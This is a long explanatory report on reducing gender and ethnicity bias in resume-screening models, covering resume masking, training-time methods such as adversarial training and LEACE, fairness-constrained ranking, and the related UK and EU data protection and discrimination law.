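In the earlier regression, recruiters deducted a point from every woman, and netball was a proxy for gender. Suppose the resumes also include first names, from which the model can infer gender correctly 95 percent of the time. The table shows how much of the penalty remains when netball is the only other proxy and when there are ten independent proxies like it.

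| Names in the training resumes | Names in the scored resumes | One proxy | Ten proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82% | 86% |
| Yes | No | 4% | 29% |
| No | No | 18% | 68% |

When the training data include names and one proxy, netball, the regression gives a woman's name a weight of −0.86 and netball only −0.11. Hiding the names at scoring then removes most of the penalty. If the employer deletes the names before training, the penalty shifts onto netball, whose weight goes from −0.11 to −0.50. This is omitted-variable bias again. Masking only at scoring works for the same reason as training with gender and neutralising it afterwards.

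Real classifiers may not behave this neatly. Most first names appear too rarely in training data for a word-counting classifier to learn which gender they suggest, so it may rely on proxies even when names are included. If an employer replaces every name with one fixed value, that value contributes the same amount to every applicant's score in a linear regression, but a neural network trained on few resumes without names may score them unpredictably. An employer could train one model with names and one without, then compare their scores on counterfactual resumes.

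An employer that prompts a ready-made LLM can mask names only in the resumes it scores, because the developer has already trained the model on text full of names. The percentages in the table don't apply to this case, and masking the names doesn't remove the LLM's associations with netball.

### How much to remove

Each further level of masking removes more clues and also more of what an employer might want to know.

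| What the employer removes | What can still reveal a group | What the employer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Names, pronouns, photographs and contact details | Colleges, languages, dates, activities and wording | Very little |
| Also listed fields such as languages, schools and exact dates | Activities, letters and job descriptions | Language skills, the standing of a degree, how recent the experience is |
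| Also whole sections on activities, volunteering and interests | Specialisms, length of career and wording | Evidence of leadership, especially from people with little paid work |
| All prose, replaced by a standard list of skills | Skills more common in one group or generation | Achievements and depth of experience |

Removing listed fields is easy to automate, but it would have hidden much more about ethnicity in the Singaporean resumes than in the Australian ones.

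Deleting whole sections is safer than deleting only the lines that look revealing. If software cuts "volunteers at a mosque" from one resume and leaves "volunteers at an animal shelter" on another, the first resume has less on it. LLMs tend to prefer resumes with more on them, so selective deletion could disadvantage the people it was meant to protect.

Replacing a resume with a standard list of skills removes style and almost all personal detail. In an example from Eightfold's paper, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, an applicant's profile describes more than a decade of experience and five recent patents in deep learning. The software turns it into 24 entries, including "Python", "Tableau" and both "Machine Learning" and "ML", and leaves out the patents and the decade of experience. The list could still hint at age, because it includes Caffe, a deep-learning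 library that was popular in the mid-2010s and has since fallen out of use. Specialisms such as hardware or testing could also hint at gender.

For human readers, a standard application form works much like masking. IZA World of Labor's review found such forms efficient once an employer has developed them, whereas blacking out details on finished applications was slow, costly and prone to error. Applicants have to do the extra work of completing the form, which may put some of them off. In Gothenburg, jobs with anonymous applications attracted 23 applicants on average, compared with 45 for jobs with ordinary applications, although the jobs differed in other ways. Potential applicants surveyed for *More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026) liked anonymised resumes best, then standard forms, and ordinary resumes least.

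### What Eightfold removes

Eightfold's paper states that its software redacts all personally identifiable information, such as name, location and phone number, then sorts the text into sections such as skills, experience and education. In privacy, that term means details that could identify a particular person. A proxy such as playing netball doesn't identify anyone, so software could remove all personally identifiable information and leave most proxies untouched. In Eightfold's test, the models received the masked resume text as well as the list of skills, so they still had the applicant's own wording.

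The test used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold compared its own model, Match Score, with nine LLMs on the same masked resumes. It counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, then divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest. This ratio was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the LLMs. GPT-4o, for example, selected 76.6 percent of Asian candidates and 59.3 percent of Native American ones.

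Masking the resumes therefore didn't produce equal outcomes by itself. The ratios can't show whether any of the models inferred race, since the groups may have differed in their qualifications. They also don't show that masking made Match Score's results more equal than the LLMs', because the LLMs received the same masked resumes. Eightfold trained Match Score on hiring data and built in other safeguards against bias, and either could explain the difference. An employer who wants to know how much information about protected characteristics remains after a vendor's masking needs a leakage test on the masked text as well as a comparison of outcomes.

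### When a proxy is also a qualification

Languages are the easiest of these cases, because employers usually know which ones a job needs. The software can check an applicant's languages against the advert and show the employer only whether the applicant meets the requirement. Only employers that ask for Tamil, such as a firm with clients in Chennai, would learn who speaks it. Helsinki hid all language skills, which is simpler but would be hard to justify for an interpreter's job.

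An employer may want to know how good the education at a women's college is, but has no use for the applicant's gender. Software can replace Newnham with the University of Cambridge and lose little information, since Newnham is one of the university's colleges. Wellesley doesn't belong to a larger university, so the software would have to remove its name or replace it with a category such as "selective liberal arts college". Åslund and Nordström Skans warn that hiding schools can harm some of the people it is meant to help, such as an immigrant with a degree from a prestigious university and an international career. Hiding the school also may not hide the applicant's origin. In their data, anonymity helped applicants with Swedish degrees more than those with foreign ones, possibly because recruiters could recognise a foreign education from its description.

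Career breaks are harder to mask, because deleting the explanation can hurt the applicant more than leaving it in. "Maternity leave, 2019–2020" reveals the applicant's gender, but without that line the resume shows an unexplained year out of work, which a recruiter or a model may treat as a bad sign. Deleting the reason for a break could hurt women, as anonymity hurt minority candidates with interrupted careers in France. Helsinki's summaries avoided this by giving the length of past experience without exact dates. A parent with six years of work and a year's leave then looks the same as someone who worked six years without a break, unless the motivation letter mentions the child. But the employer can no longer tell how recent the experience is, which matters more for a surgeon than for a receptionist.

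## What can be changed in the model instead of the resume?

A developer can leave the resume alone and change how the model learns from past applications, what its internal numbers contain, or how it turns scores into a shortlist. Most of these methods require knowing the gender or ethnicity of at least some applicants, which masking tries to hide from the software.

### Training with gender and scoring without it

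Pope and Sydnor's method keeps gender in the training data and neutralises its effect afterwards. In the netball example, where recruiters deducted a point from every woman, training with gender lets the model attribute that deduction to gender instead of assigning part of it to proxies such as netball.

1. Fit the regression with skill, netball and gender as inputs, which gives gender a weight of −1 and netball a weight of zero.
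2. Score new applicants using their own skill and netball entries, but give everyone the same value for gender, namely the average in the training data. Half of the past applicants were women, so the value is 0.5 and everyone loses half a point.

The table shows the scores of four applicants with a skill of 70.

| Applicant | Recruiters' old score | Gender deleted before training | Gender included, then averaged |
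|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, netball | 69 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| Woman, no netball | 69 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Man, netball | 70 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| Man, no netball | 70 | 69.6 | 69.5 |

The model can score a new applicant without their gender, and the developer doesn't need to know which features are proxies. If the resumes contained ten features like netball, all ten weights would return to zero together. In a linear regression, any fixed value for gender would rank the applicants in the same order, but using the average keeps scores at their usual level.

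When the groups differ in a relevant feature, the method removes the proxy effect and leaves the rest of the gap. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) illustrates this with 100 invented defendants, half Black and half white, whom a court might release before trial. The model predicts who will miss a court date. Eighty percent of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with 30 percent of the white defendants.

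| Treatment of race | Weight on a criminal record | Average predicted risk, Black | Average predicted risk, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training and prediction | 0.541 | 80% | 20% |
| Deleted before training | 0.707 | 67% | 32% |
| Used in training, then averaged | 0.541 | 64% | 37% |

Deleting race inflates the weight on a criminal record by 0.166. Averaging over race removes that inflation, but a gap of 27 percentage points remains because more of the Black defendants have a record. The method may therefore not give an employer equal shortlisting rates.

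Yang and Dobbie also tested the method on pretrial data from New York City, where it substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. Pope and Sydnor illustrated their method with data closer to hiring, from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers and refers some to re-employment services. They report that it keeps more accuracy than banning every contentious variable. As of 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no one using the method in practice, and they suspect that developers avoid it because the law seems to forbid giving a model the protected characteristic at all.

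### Biases that remain after neutralising

The method corrects a penalty that recruiters applied to women as women, but not one that they applied to netball. Suppose an employer masked names years ago, and its recruiters deducted a point whenever they saw netball because it suggested a woman. Men who play netball lost the point too, so the regression gives netball a weight of −1 whether or not gender is an input, and averaging over gender changes nothing. The audit in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* would also miss the problem, because it looks for weights that shrink when the characteristic is added, and this one doesn't. To catch it, someone would have to ask whether netball matters to the job.

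Qualifications can also reflect bias from earlier in a career. If a previous employer promoted men faster, an able woman may be an "analyst" where an equally able man is a "senior analyst". Even if the regression correctly weights the senior title as a predictor of past scores, the woman will still score lower than the man. Yang and Dobbie raise the same concern about criminal records, which partly reflect where and whom the police choose to search.

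Recruiters may also have valued the same qualification differently in men and women. If a certificate earned men two points and women one, a regression with a single weight for certificates will give them a weight in between. To correct this, Yang and Dobbie propose fitting the model only to the group that didn't suffer the bias and applying it to everyone. A model fitted to men's scores would give every certificate two points. It also couldn't learn a weight for Wellesley or Newnham, since no man in its training data went there. This method doesn't always narrow the gap. In the invented court data, a criminal record predicts missed court dates more strongly among white defendants, so the version fitted to them gives it a weight of 0.666 and leaves a gap of 33 points, compared with 27.

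Skills that a resume doesn't show are also a problem, because the model's weight on gender then includes any real gender difference in those skills as well as the recruiters' penalty. Averaging over gender removes both.

Separating the effect of gender from the effect of netball also depends on the model being a regression with plenty of data. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* notes that when one variable copies another, the two are equally useful for prediction. A large neural network that receives both a gender input and a full resume can fit the old scores by using the input, or by inferring gender from the pronouns and ignoring the input. Setting the input to 0.5 at scoring helps only if the network uses it. Masking names and pronouns before training makes the input more useful to the network than the text, so masking and the gender input may work better together. Counterfactual resumes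 can then show whether netball still affects the network's scores.

### Training against an adversary

A developer can also try to make the network forget gender. Adversarial training uses three parts, and the developer trains them together.

- An encoder turns each resume into a vector.
- A classifier uses the vector for the real task, such as predicting which jobs suit the applicant.
- An adversary uses the same vector to guess the applicant's gender.

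The adversary adjusts its weights to guess better. The encoder adjusts its own to help the classifier and hinder the adversary, by minimising

classifier's error − λ × adversary's error,

where λ sets how much hiding gender matters compared with doing the task. If all goes well, the vectors end up useful for the task and useless for guessing gender.

The largest test on resumes is a Dutch study, *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022), which used 904,576 resumes from the recruitment company DPG. The company had removed all names, including those of employers, along with dates, addresses and contact details. The researchers took gender from the first name and represented each resume as the average of its word vectors. They compared three versions of the vectors: the originals, a version trained after they had replaced words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones,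 and a version trained against an adversary. They then matched each of 10,000 resumes to the most similar of 23,501 job adverts and compared the salaries.

| Version of the vectors | AUROC for gender | Correct guesses | Yearly salary gap in men's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 86% | €1,680 |
| Neutral words | 0.93 | 85% | €1,900 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | 82% | €180 |

The starting figure of 0.94 is high partly because the resumes cover every kind of work. Women outnumbered men nearly four to one among those interested in secretarial jobs, while men outnumbered women more than eleven to one in technology. Much of what the classifier learned must therefore have been differences in occupation between men and women.

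The remaining €180 difference in salary is small enough to be chance, even though the researchers never trained the vectors to equalise pay. But the classifier could still usually identify gender. Its share of correct guesses fell only from 86 to 82 percent, although its AUROC fell sharply. This can happen if the classifier now gives nearly everyone one of two ratings, which ranks people more coarsely but still puts most of them in the right group.

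The gap may have closed partly because the recommendations got worse. Recommending jobs at random would also give men and women equal average salaries. Rus and colleagues had no data on whether the recommended jobs suited anyone, so they checked how well the vectors predicted which of 21 industries each person wanted to work in. Accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, but most people want to work in few of the 21 industries, so a model can be accurate by mostly predicting no. The share of real interests that the model identified fell from 37 to 21 percent overall and from 45 to 9 percent for legal jobs.

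Gaps in different industries also offset one another. After adversarial training, the pay gap between jobs recommended to women and to men shrank in 16 industries and grew in five. In education and research, the jobs recommended to women went from paying €1.39 an hour more than men's to paying €1.41 less. In IT, they went from paying €0.24 less to paying €1.50 more.

### What the adversary misses

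Vectors can still reveal gender even after the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They had hiring in mind but found no suitable public data, so they used tweets. Their networks learned to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. Each group made up half of the data, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

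In every case the adversary's accuracy ended up at about 50 percent. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same vectors.

| Task | Characteristic | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
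| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed very little information about gender and age, although the adversary's own score suggested that it had removed all of it. A new classifier predicted protected characteristics even more accurately on tweets that the encoder hadn't seen during training. In the sentiment task, its accuracy for race rose from 56.0 to 59.7 percent.

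A likely reason is that the adversary is trained on vectors that keep changing, while a new classifier is trained on fixed ones. The encoder only has to make the current adversary fail, which it can do by encoding the information in a form the adversary hasn't yet learned to detect. Rare words may also have contributed, because the encoder had few chances to adjust them. The tweets whose writers' race remained easy to guess contained rarer words, and words such as "Wellesley" and "silat" are also rare on resumes.

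Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the figure for race in the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but the best design varied by task and none removed everything. Raising λ to 5 in the sentiment task left the network unable to predict sentiment better than chance.

Under the R² rule and the normal-curve assumptions, leftover information that allows 56 percent accuracy would let through about 2 percent of an old penalty, and 63 percent accuracy would let through about 10 percent. Before adversarial training, about 12 and 24 percent of the penalty would have got through. So the method can be useful even when it fails to hide the characteristic, as long as nobody relies on the adversary's score to measure the result. Tweets are much shorter than resumes, though, and the Dutch figures suggest that far more gender information can survive in a resume.

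### Erasing gender from the vectors

Developers can also calculate where gender lies in existing vectors and subtract it, rather than train an encoder to hide it. Researchers first did this with word vectors, removing each word's position along a line from "he" to "she" so that "programmer" would no longer be closer to words for men. On the masked American IT resumes, Parasurama and Sedoc's classifier predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.68 using ordinary word vectors and 0.67 using debiased ones.

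The effect is small because debiasing changes what a word's vector implies about gender, but not who writes the word. "Forklift" still has a recognisable vector and still appears mostly on men's resumes, so a classifier trained on resumes can relearn the word's connection to gender. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) makes the broader criticism that such methods hide the gender bias in word vectors without removing it.

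A more thorough method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), works on the vectors of whole resumes and uses the applicants' actual genders. It finds the smallest change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance, that makes the average vector the same for women and men. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier trained in a standard way, such as by logistic regression, can predict gender from the vectors better than by giving everyone the same answer. This is mathematically proven, so unlike an adversary's score, it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to find the information.

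The guarantee doesn't cover classifiers that combine features in other ways. Suppose each resume's vector has two numbers. Half of the women have (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half of the men have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would not change the vectors, and a logistic regression would give everyone a 50 percent chance of being a woman. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A neural network can learn to multiply, and an LLM passes its vectors through many layers that could do something similar. The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the change. If a developer calculates it on engineers' resumes, the averages for male and female nurses may still differ.

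When the average vectors for men and women are equal, any linear score calculated from the vectors also has the same average for both groups, which a developer may not want. Suppose women in a balanced pool would average 74 points on merit and men 70. After erasure, both groups average 72, and women lose their advantage. LEACE does this by moving each applicant's vector in proportion to the best linear estimate of their gender, so a man whose resume resembles a woman's loses points too. Used in this way, erasing gender from the vectors amounts to equalising average scores by means of proxies.

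### Constraining the outcome

Some developers aim for equal or representative outcomes directly. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn does this in the tool recruiters use to search for candidates. The software leaves the scoring model unchanged and reorders its results. Suppose 40 percent of the candidates who meet a recruiter's search criteria are women. The software fills the list from the top and normally picks the highest-scoring candidate left. If that would leave women with less than 40 percent of the places filled so far, rounded down, it picks the highest-scoring woman left instead. It does the same for men at 60 percent. The first ten results then include at least four women, even if ranking by score alone would have included only two.

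In an online test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant effect on LinkedIn's business metrics. The company extended the system to all users of the tool. The method works with any model that produces scores, but it keeps the model's order within each group, so if the model gives lower scores to women who play netball, they stay below the other women. The 40 percent target comes from the candidates who match the search, so it is too low if women are less likely to list the keyword that a recruiter searches for.

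A developer can also adjust the inputs to a finished model, which may suit an employer who can't retrain a vendor's product. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) tested this in a simulation where two features together acted as a proxy for group membership. Deleting one of them and retraining raised a measure of disparity from 14.0 to 24.8 percent. Altering the disadvantaged group's features before they reached the original model reduced the disparity to zero. But the software needs data on who belongs to that group, as LinkedIn's does.

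### The hair-length objection

Many developers prefer not to use gender when scoring applicants, often for legal reasons. A popular compromise is to use gender only in training, to require that men and women pass at similar rates, and then deploy a model that doesn't take gender as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this compromise benefits the wrong people.

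Their example is an invented employer that has always hired on experience alone. Male applicants average 11 years of experience and female applicants average 5, so the employer hires more men. Women also tend to have longer hair, which has never affected hiring. The researchers trained a model on 70 percent of 2,000 such applicants, with a constraint to equalise hiring rates between men and women. The model couldn't use gender as an input, so it scored long-haired applicants higher. This equalised the rates almost perfectly, but the model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the employer would have hired under the old process. It also selected several long-haired men who had less experience than those women.

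If women's hair is 10 centimetres longer on average, a score that counts each centimetre as 0.6 years of experience makes up for the six-year difference. A woman with 13 years of experience and 5 centimetres of hair then scores 16, and a man with 8 years and 20 centimetres scores 20.

Resumes don't list hair length, but they do list specialisms, which could also act as a proxy for gender. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a model that favours applicants from human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over applicants from machine learning. This correction is meant to help women, but it would disadvantage a woman in machine learning.

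Lipton and colleagues also tried the constraint on about 9,000 real applications to an American master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Without the constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. The constraint raised this to 77.6 percent, the most it could achieve. It also turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other details resembled men's.

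The researchers propose instead using gender openly and setting a separate cut-off for each group. The employer takes the women just below the old cut-off and, if places are limited, drops the men just above it. These changes reduce predicted quality the least, and a model without access to gender can't reliably identify them. The researchers prove that no model that ignores gender can be more accurate at the same hiring rates. In the admissions data, separate cut-offs brought women's admission rate to 78.3 percent of men's at the same accuracy as the constraint, which was hardly an improvement. They could bring it to about 100 percent if accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point. On four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs came much closer to equal rates than the constraint did.

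### How far the objection reaches

The hair-length example depends on a real difference in experience between men and women. When they are equally qualified and the old scores were biased, requiring the same average score for both can help. In the netball example, men and women are equally skilled, so a score based on skill and netball can have the same average for both only if netball gets no weight. The constraint therefore removes a distortion that deleting gender had created. Whether it makes the model reward an irrelevant proxy or stops the model from penalizing one depends on whether the groups' qualifications differ, which an employer may not know.

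Pope and Sydnor's method also uses gender only in training, but it doesn't force equal outcomes. For the invented employer, it would give hair a weight of zero, since hair never explained a past decision, and would leave the gap in hiring rates. An employer worried about rewarding proxies can therefore still use gender in training if it accepts whatever gap the qualifications produce.

The accuracy argument is weaker when the labels are biased. In the admissions experiment, the researchers invented rejections of women, and the models scored as more accurate when they reproduced them. Losing that accuracy does the university no harm. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that much fairness research starts from similarly biased data, and they leave the problem unsolved.

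Better proxies also make the misdirected benefits rarer. Gender could be predicted from the admissions data with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the constrained model often treated men as if they were women. Masked resumes reveal gender much more clearly, so a constrained model would make fewer such mistakes. But as Lipton and colleagues point out, a model that can infer everyone's gender from other features can apply any gender-specific rule without having gender as an input. It would then treat men and women differently while appearing blind to gender. Developers would also have a reason to add features that reveal gender but are unrelated to ability.

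Separate cut-offs don't change the order of candidates within each group, so any unfairness in that order remains. If a developer deleted gender before training a model on scores that penalised women, the model ranks women who play netball below equally skilled women who don't, even with a lower cut-off for women. Neutralising gender before setting the cut-offs would fix both this ranking and the disparity between men and women, if the law allows it.

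### Applying these methods to LLMs

An employer who prompts a ready-made LLM has no regression to refit or encoder to train. Asking the model to be neutral had little effect in the Bocconi team's tests. The employer's other options depend on how much access it has to the model.

A company that has only a model's scores can reorder the results, as LinkedIn does, or choose between models by comparing their outcomes. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys chose model settings partly by comparing outcomes, but this didn't close the gap.

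A developer who controls the product's design can limit the LLM to extracting facts and use a simpler model for scoring. The LLM would record years of experience, certificates and whether the applicant meets each requirement. A regression trained on past decisions, with gender included as a variable, would then weight those facts. Pope and Sydnor's method applies directly to such a regression. The LLM could still introduce bias during extraction, for example by describing the same project as leadership for one applicant and support for another.

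With an open-weight model, a developer can edit the model's internal numbers, as Karvonen and Marks did in 2025. Their midpoint edit equalises the groups' averages along one direction, much as LEACE does for whole vectors. It worked well in their tests, but the later layers of an LLM could still recover the characteristic after a linear edit. Nguyen and Tan had trouble with new prompt formats, so a developer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes.

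Pope and Sydnor's idea could also be applied through the prompt alone. The software would score each masked resume twice, once with the applicant described as a woman and once as a man, and average the results, so no one would need to know the applicant's real gender. In the earlier example, a resume scores 74 with robotics and 70 with netball, purely because netball suggests a woman. Both versions would score 70 as a woman and 74 as a man, so both would average 72. Averaging won't help if the LLM lowers the score for the hobby itself, and an employer would first have to check that stating a gender doesn't change the LLM's scoring in other ways.

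## What does the law say about inferred characteristics and proxies?

Data protection law limits what personal information an organisation may create and use, including guesses about a person's ethnicity. Discrimination law governs how an employer treats applicants, whether or not its software guessed anything about them. The two can conflict, because an employer that doesn't know its applicants' gender or ethnicity can't easily check whether its screening model discriminates.

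### Guessing characteristics to monitor bias

Several of the recruitment companies that the ICO audited guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity to check their tools for bias. Deliberate guesses about ethnicity are special category data, which a company may use only if it has both a lawful basis and an additional condition. The ICO objected to the guessing partly because some of the companies had not identified an additional condition.

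The ICO considered the guesses too inaccurate. They were also limited to broad categories such as "Asian", and they covered only gender, ethnicity and age, so a company could not use them to look for bias against disabled applicants.

Wrong guesses also make bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool shortlists 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, in a pool with equal numbers of each. The ratio of the two rates is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule that many of the audited companies used, because the rule requires at least 0.8. If the company guesses each applicant's gender and is right 80 percent of the time, each group it labels will include some people of the other gender. The apparent rates are then 47.6 percent for men and 40.4 percent for women, so the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes.

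One company let recruiters filter candidates in or out by the gender and ethnicity it had inferred, which the ICO considered unlikely to be fair or lawful. Companies that didn't measure bias usually relied on removing demographic details and proxies from the input. The ICO recommends testing the outputs regularly and asking candidates directly for their demographic details in an optional survey once recruitment is over.

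Practice seems to have moved that way. According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a chapter of its 2026 report on employers, most of the tools now end with an optional demographic question, and employers use the answers only to monitor bias. The chapter also states that employers are responsible for the tools they use, even if another company built them.

### What Jobindex could no longer see

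Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, stopped asking new users for their gender and age in September 2021. It also removed names and photographs from recruiters' search results so that recruiters would not consider these details. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, had to work out each person's gender before they could measure whether the site treated women and men alike.

They used about 600,000 records in which people had given both a first name and a gender, and assigned other people the gender most common for their first name. In tests, this method classified 94.5 percent of people, with an F1 of more than 0.99. About 41 percent of the CVs in the database had a self-reported gender. They inferred gender from names for another 36 percent, and the rest remained unknown.

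The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The site's recommendation software put women among its top candidates at 70 percent of the rate for men. When recruiters searched without using the software, they contacted women at 81 percent of the rate for men. When they looked at the recommendations first, they contacted women at 85 percent of the rate for men. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed.

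Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned from data from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs. That is possible, but the study doesn't test whether the software infers gender. Its figures compare all the women in the database with all the men, so differences in occupation or experience could explain part of the gap.

Without the guesses, Jobindex could have measured the gap only among people who registered before September 2021, who will become less typical of its users over time. The ICO's concern about accuracy matters little here, because with names this reliable the ratio in the earlier example would still be 0.76. It matters more for ethnicity. Kaya and Bogers had no information about cultural background, and warn that a method based on names may misclassify people from some backgrounds more than others. They left age for future work. Jobindex had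 also stopped collecting age, and first names predict it much less reliably.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has EU and UK versions, gives special protection to genetic data, some biometric data, data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and data revealing ethnicity, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. Sex and age do not get this special protection, so Jobindex's researchers had an easier legal position with gender than they would have had with ethnicity.

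The list originated in a 1981 Council of Europe convention, which also left out sex. One likely reason is that sex and date of birth appear on so many routine records that extra restrictions would have affected almost every payroll. An organisation that guesses gender still needs a lawful basis and must be fair and open about it, but doesn't need the additional condition.

For characteristics on the list, British and EU law seem to treat accidental inference differently. The ICO's *What is special category data?* bases the test on the organisation's intention. A name in a customer database is not special category data merely because someone could infer ethnicity from it. It becomes special category data if the organisation intends to make that inference or to treat someone differently because of it, whether or not the inference is correct.

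By this standard, an employer is not in breach just because its screening model happens to encode ethnicity, but some of the tests for that encoding might put it in breach. An employer that trains a leakage classifier to predict ethnicity from masked resumes, or asks an LLM to guess it, intends the inference, so it needs a legal condition for the test even if it needed none for the screening. British law has a condition for monitoring equality of opportunity, but it doesn't cover using the data to make decisions about particular people.

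The legal consequences are less clear if an employer keeps using a model after learning from a test that it marks down Malay applicants. Knowing about an effect is not quite the same as intending it, though a regulator might give little weight to the distinction.

The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials to declare their private interests, and an official body published the declarations online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could deduce the officials' sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the declarations counted as processing special category data, even though none of them mentioned sexual orientation.

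The court went further in a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), holding that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even where no prescription was needed and the customer might have been buying for someone else.

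None of these cases was about resumes, but a resume that lists Tamil as a language and volunteering at a temple reveals at least as much as a partner's name does. If a court applied the same reasoning, many EU employers would be handling special category data whenever they opened an application. Masking would help them under data protection law by reducing how much of this data they hold, but only to the extent that the remaining text no longer reveals the characteristic.

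### Decisions without a person

Extra rules apply when software makes a significant decision about someone with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO found that many British employers were probably using software this way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British rules. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

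The relaxation does not extend to special category data. Under the ICO's draft guidance chapter *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), an employer that bases such a decision even partly on inferred ethnicity needs the applicant's explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or legal authority. The last two also require a substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show when the applicant wants the job.

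The consultation on that draft closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

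EU law keeps the older, stricter rule on automated decisions, which can apply to vendors as well as employers. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. A resume score that recruiters almost always follow could be treated the same way. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen AI recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

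### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is classed as high-risk. Its developers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers that use the system must tell applicants about its use and assign competent people to oversee it.

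The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for recruitment systems. On that timetable, the duties don't bind vendors and employers yet.

Since February 2025, a ban has applied to software that uses biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban could cover a system that inferred ethnicity from an applicant's photograph, but it would not cover one that relied on the applicant's hobbies, because hobbies are not biometric data.

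The Act also eases the conflict that Jobindex ran into. Article 10(5) lets developers of high-risk systems process special category data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not cover employers who use the developers' products. The Commission's 2025 proposal sought to extend it to them, and to systems that are not high-risk. Nobody needs this permission to process data on gender, because it is not special category data.

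### Discrimination law in Britain and the EU

British and EU law distinguish direct discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. It can rarely justify direct discrimination, except on the basis of age.

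Direct discrimination doesn't require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people who had reached state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so pension age was an exact proxy for sex among 61-year-olds. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners.

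Most resume proxies are much less closely tied to a protected characteristic. A model that deducts points for netball also deducts them from men who play, so a woman would probably have to claim indirect rather than direct discrimination. A deduction for attending Newnham College is harder to classify, because it affects only women but doesn't affect most of them.

British law also protects people from employers who treat them badly in the mistaken belief that they have a protected characteristic. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police force turned down an officer because it thought her hearing loss would become a disability, and she won although she was not disabled. A Chinese man might have a similar claim if he could prove that a model gave him a lower score because it wrongly inferred that he was Malay from the fact that he practises silat.

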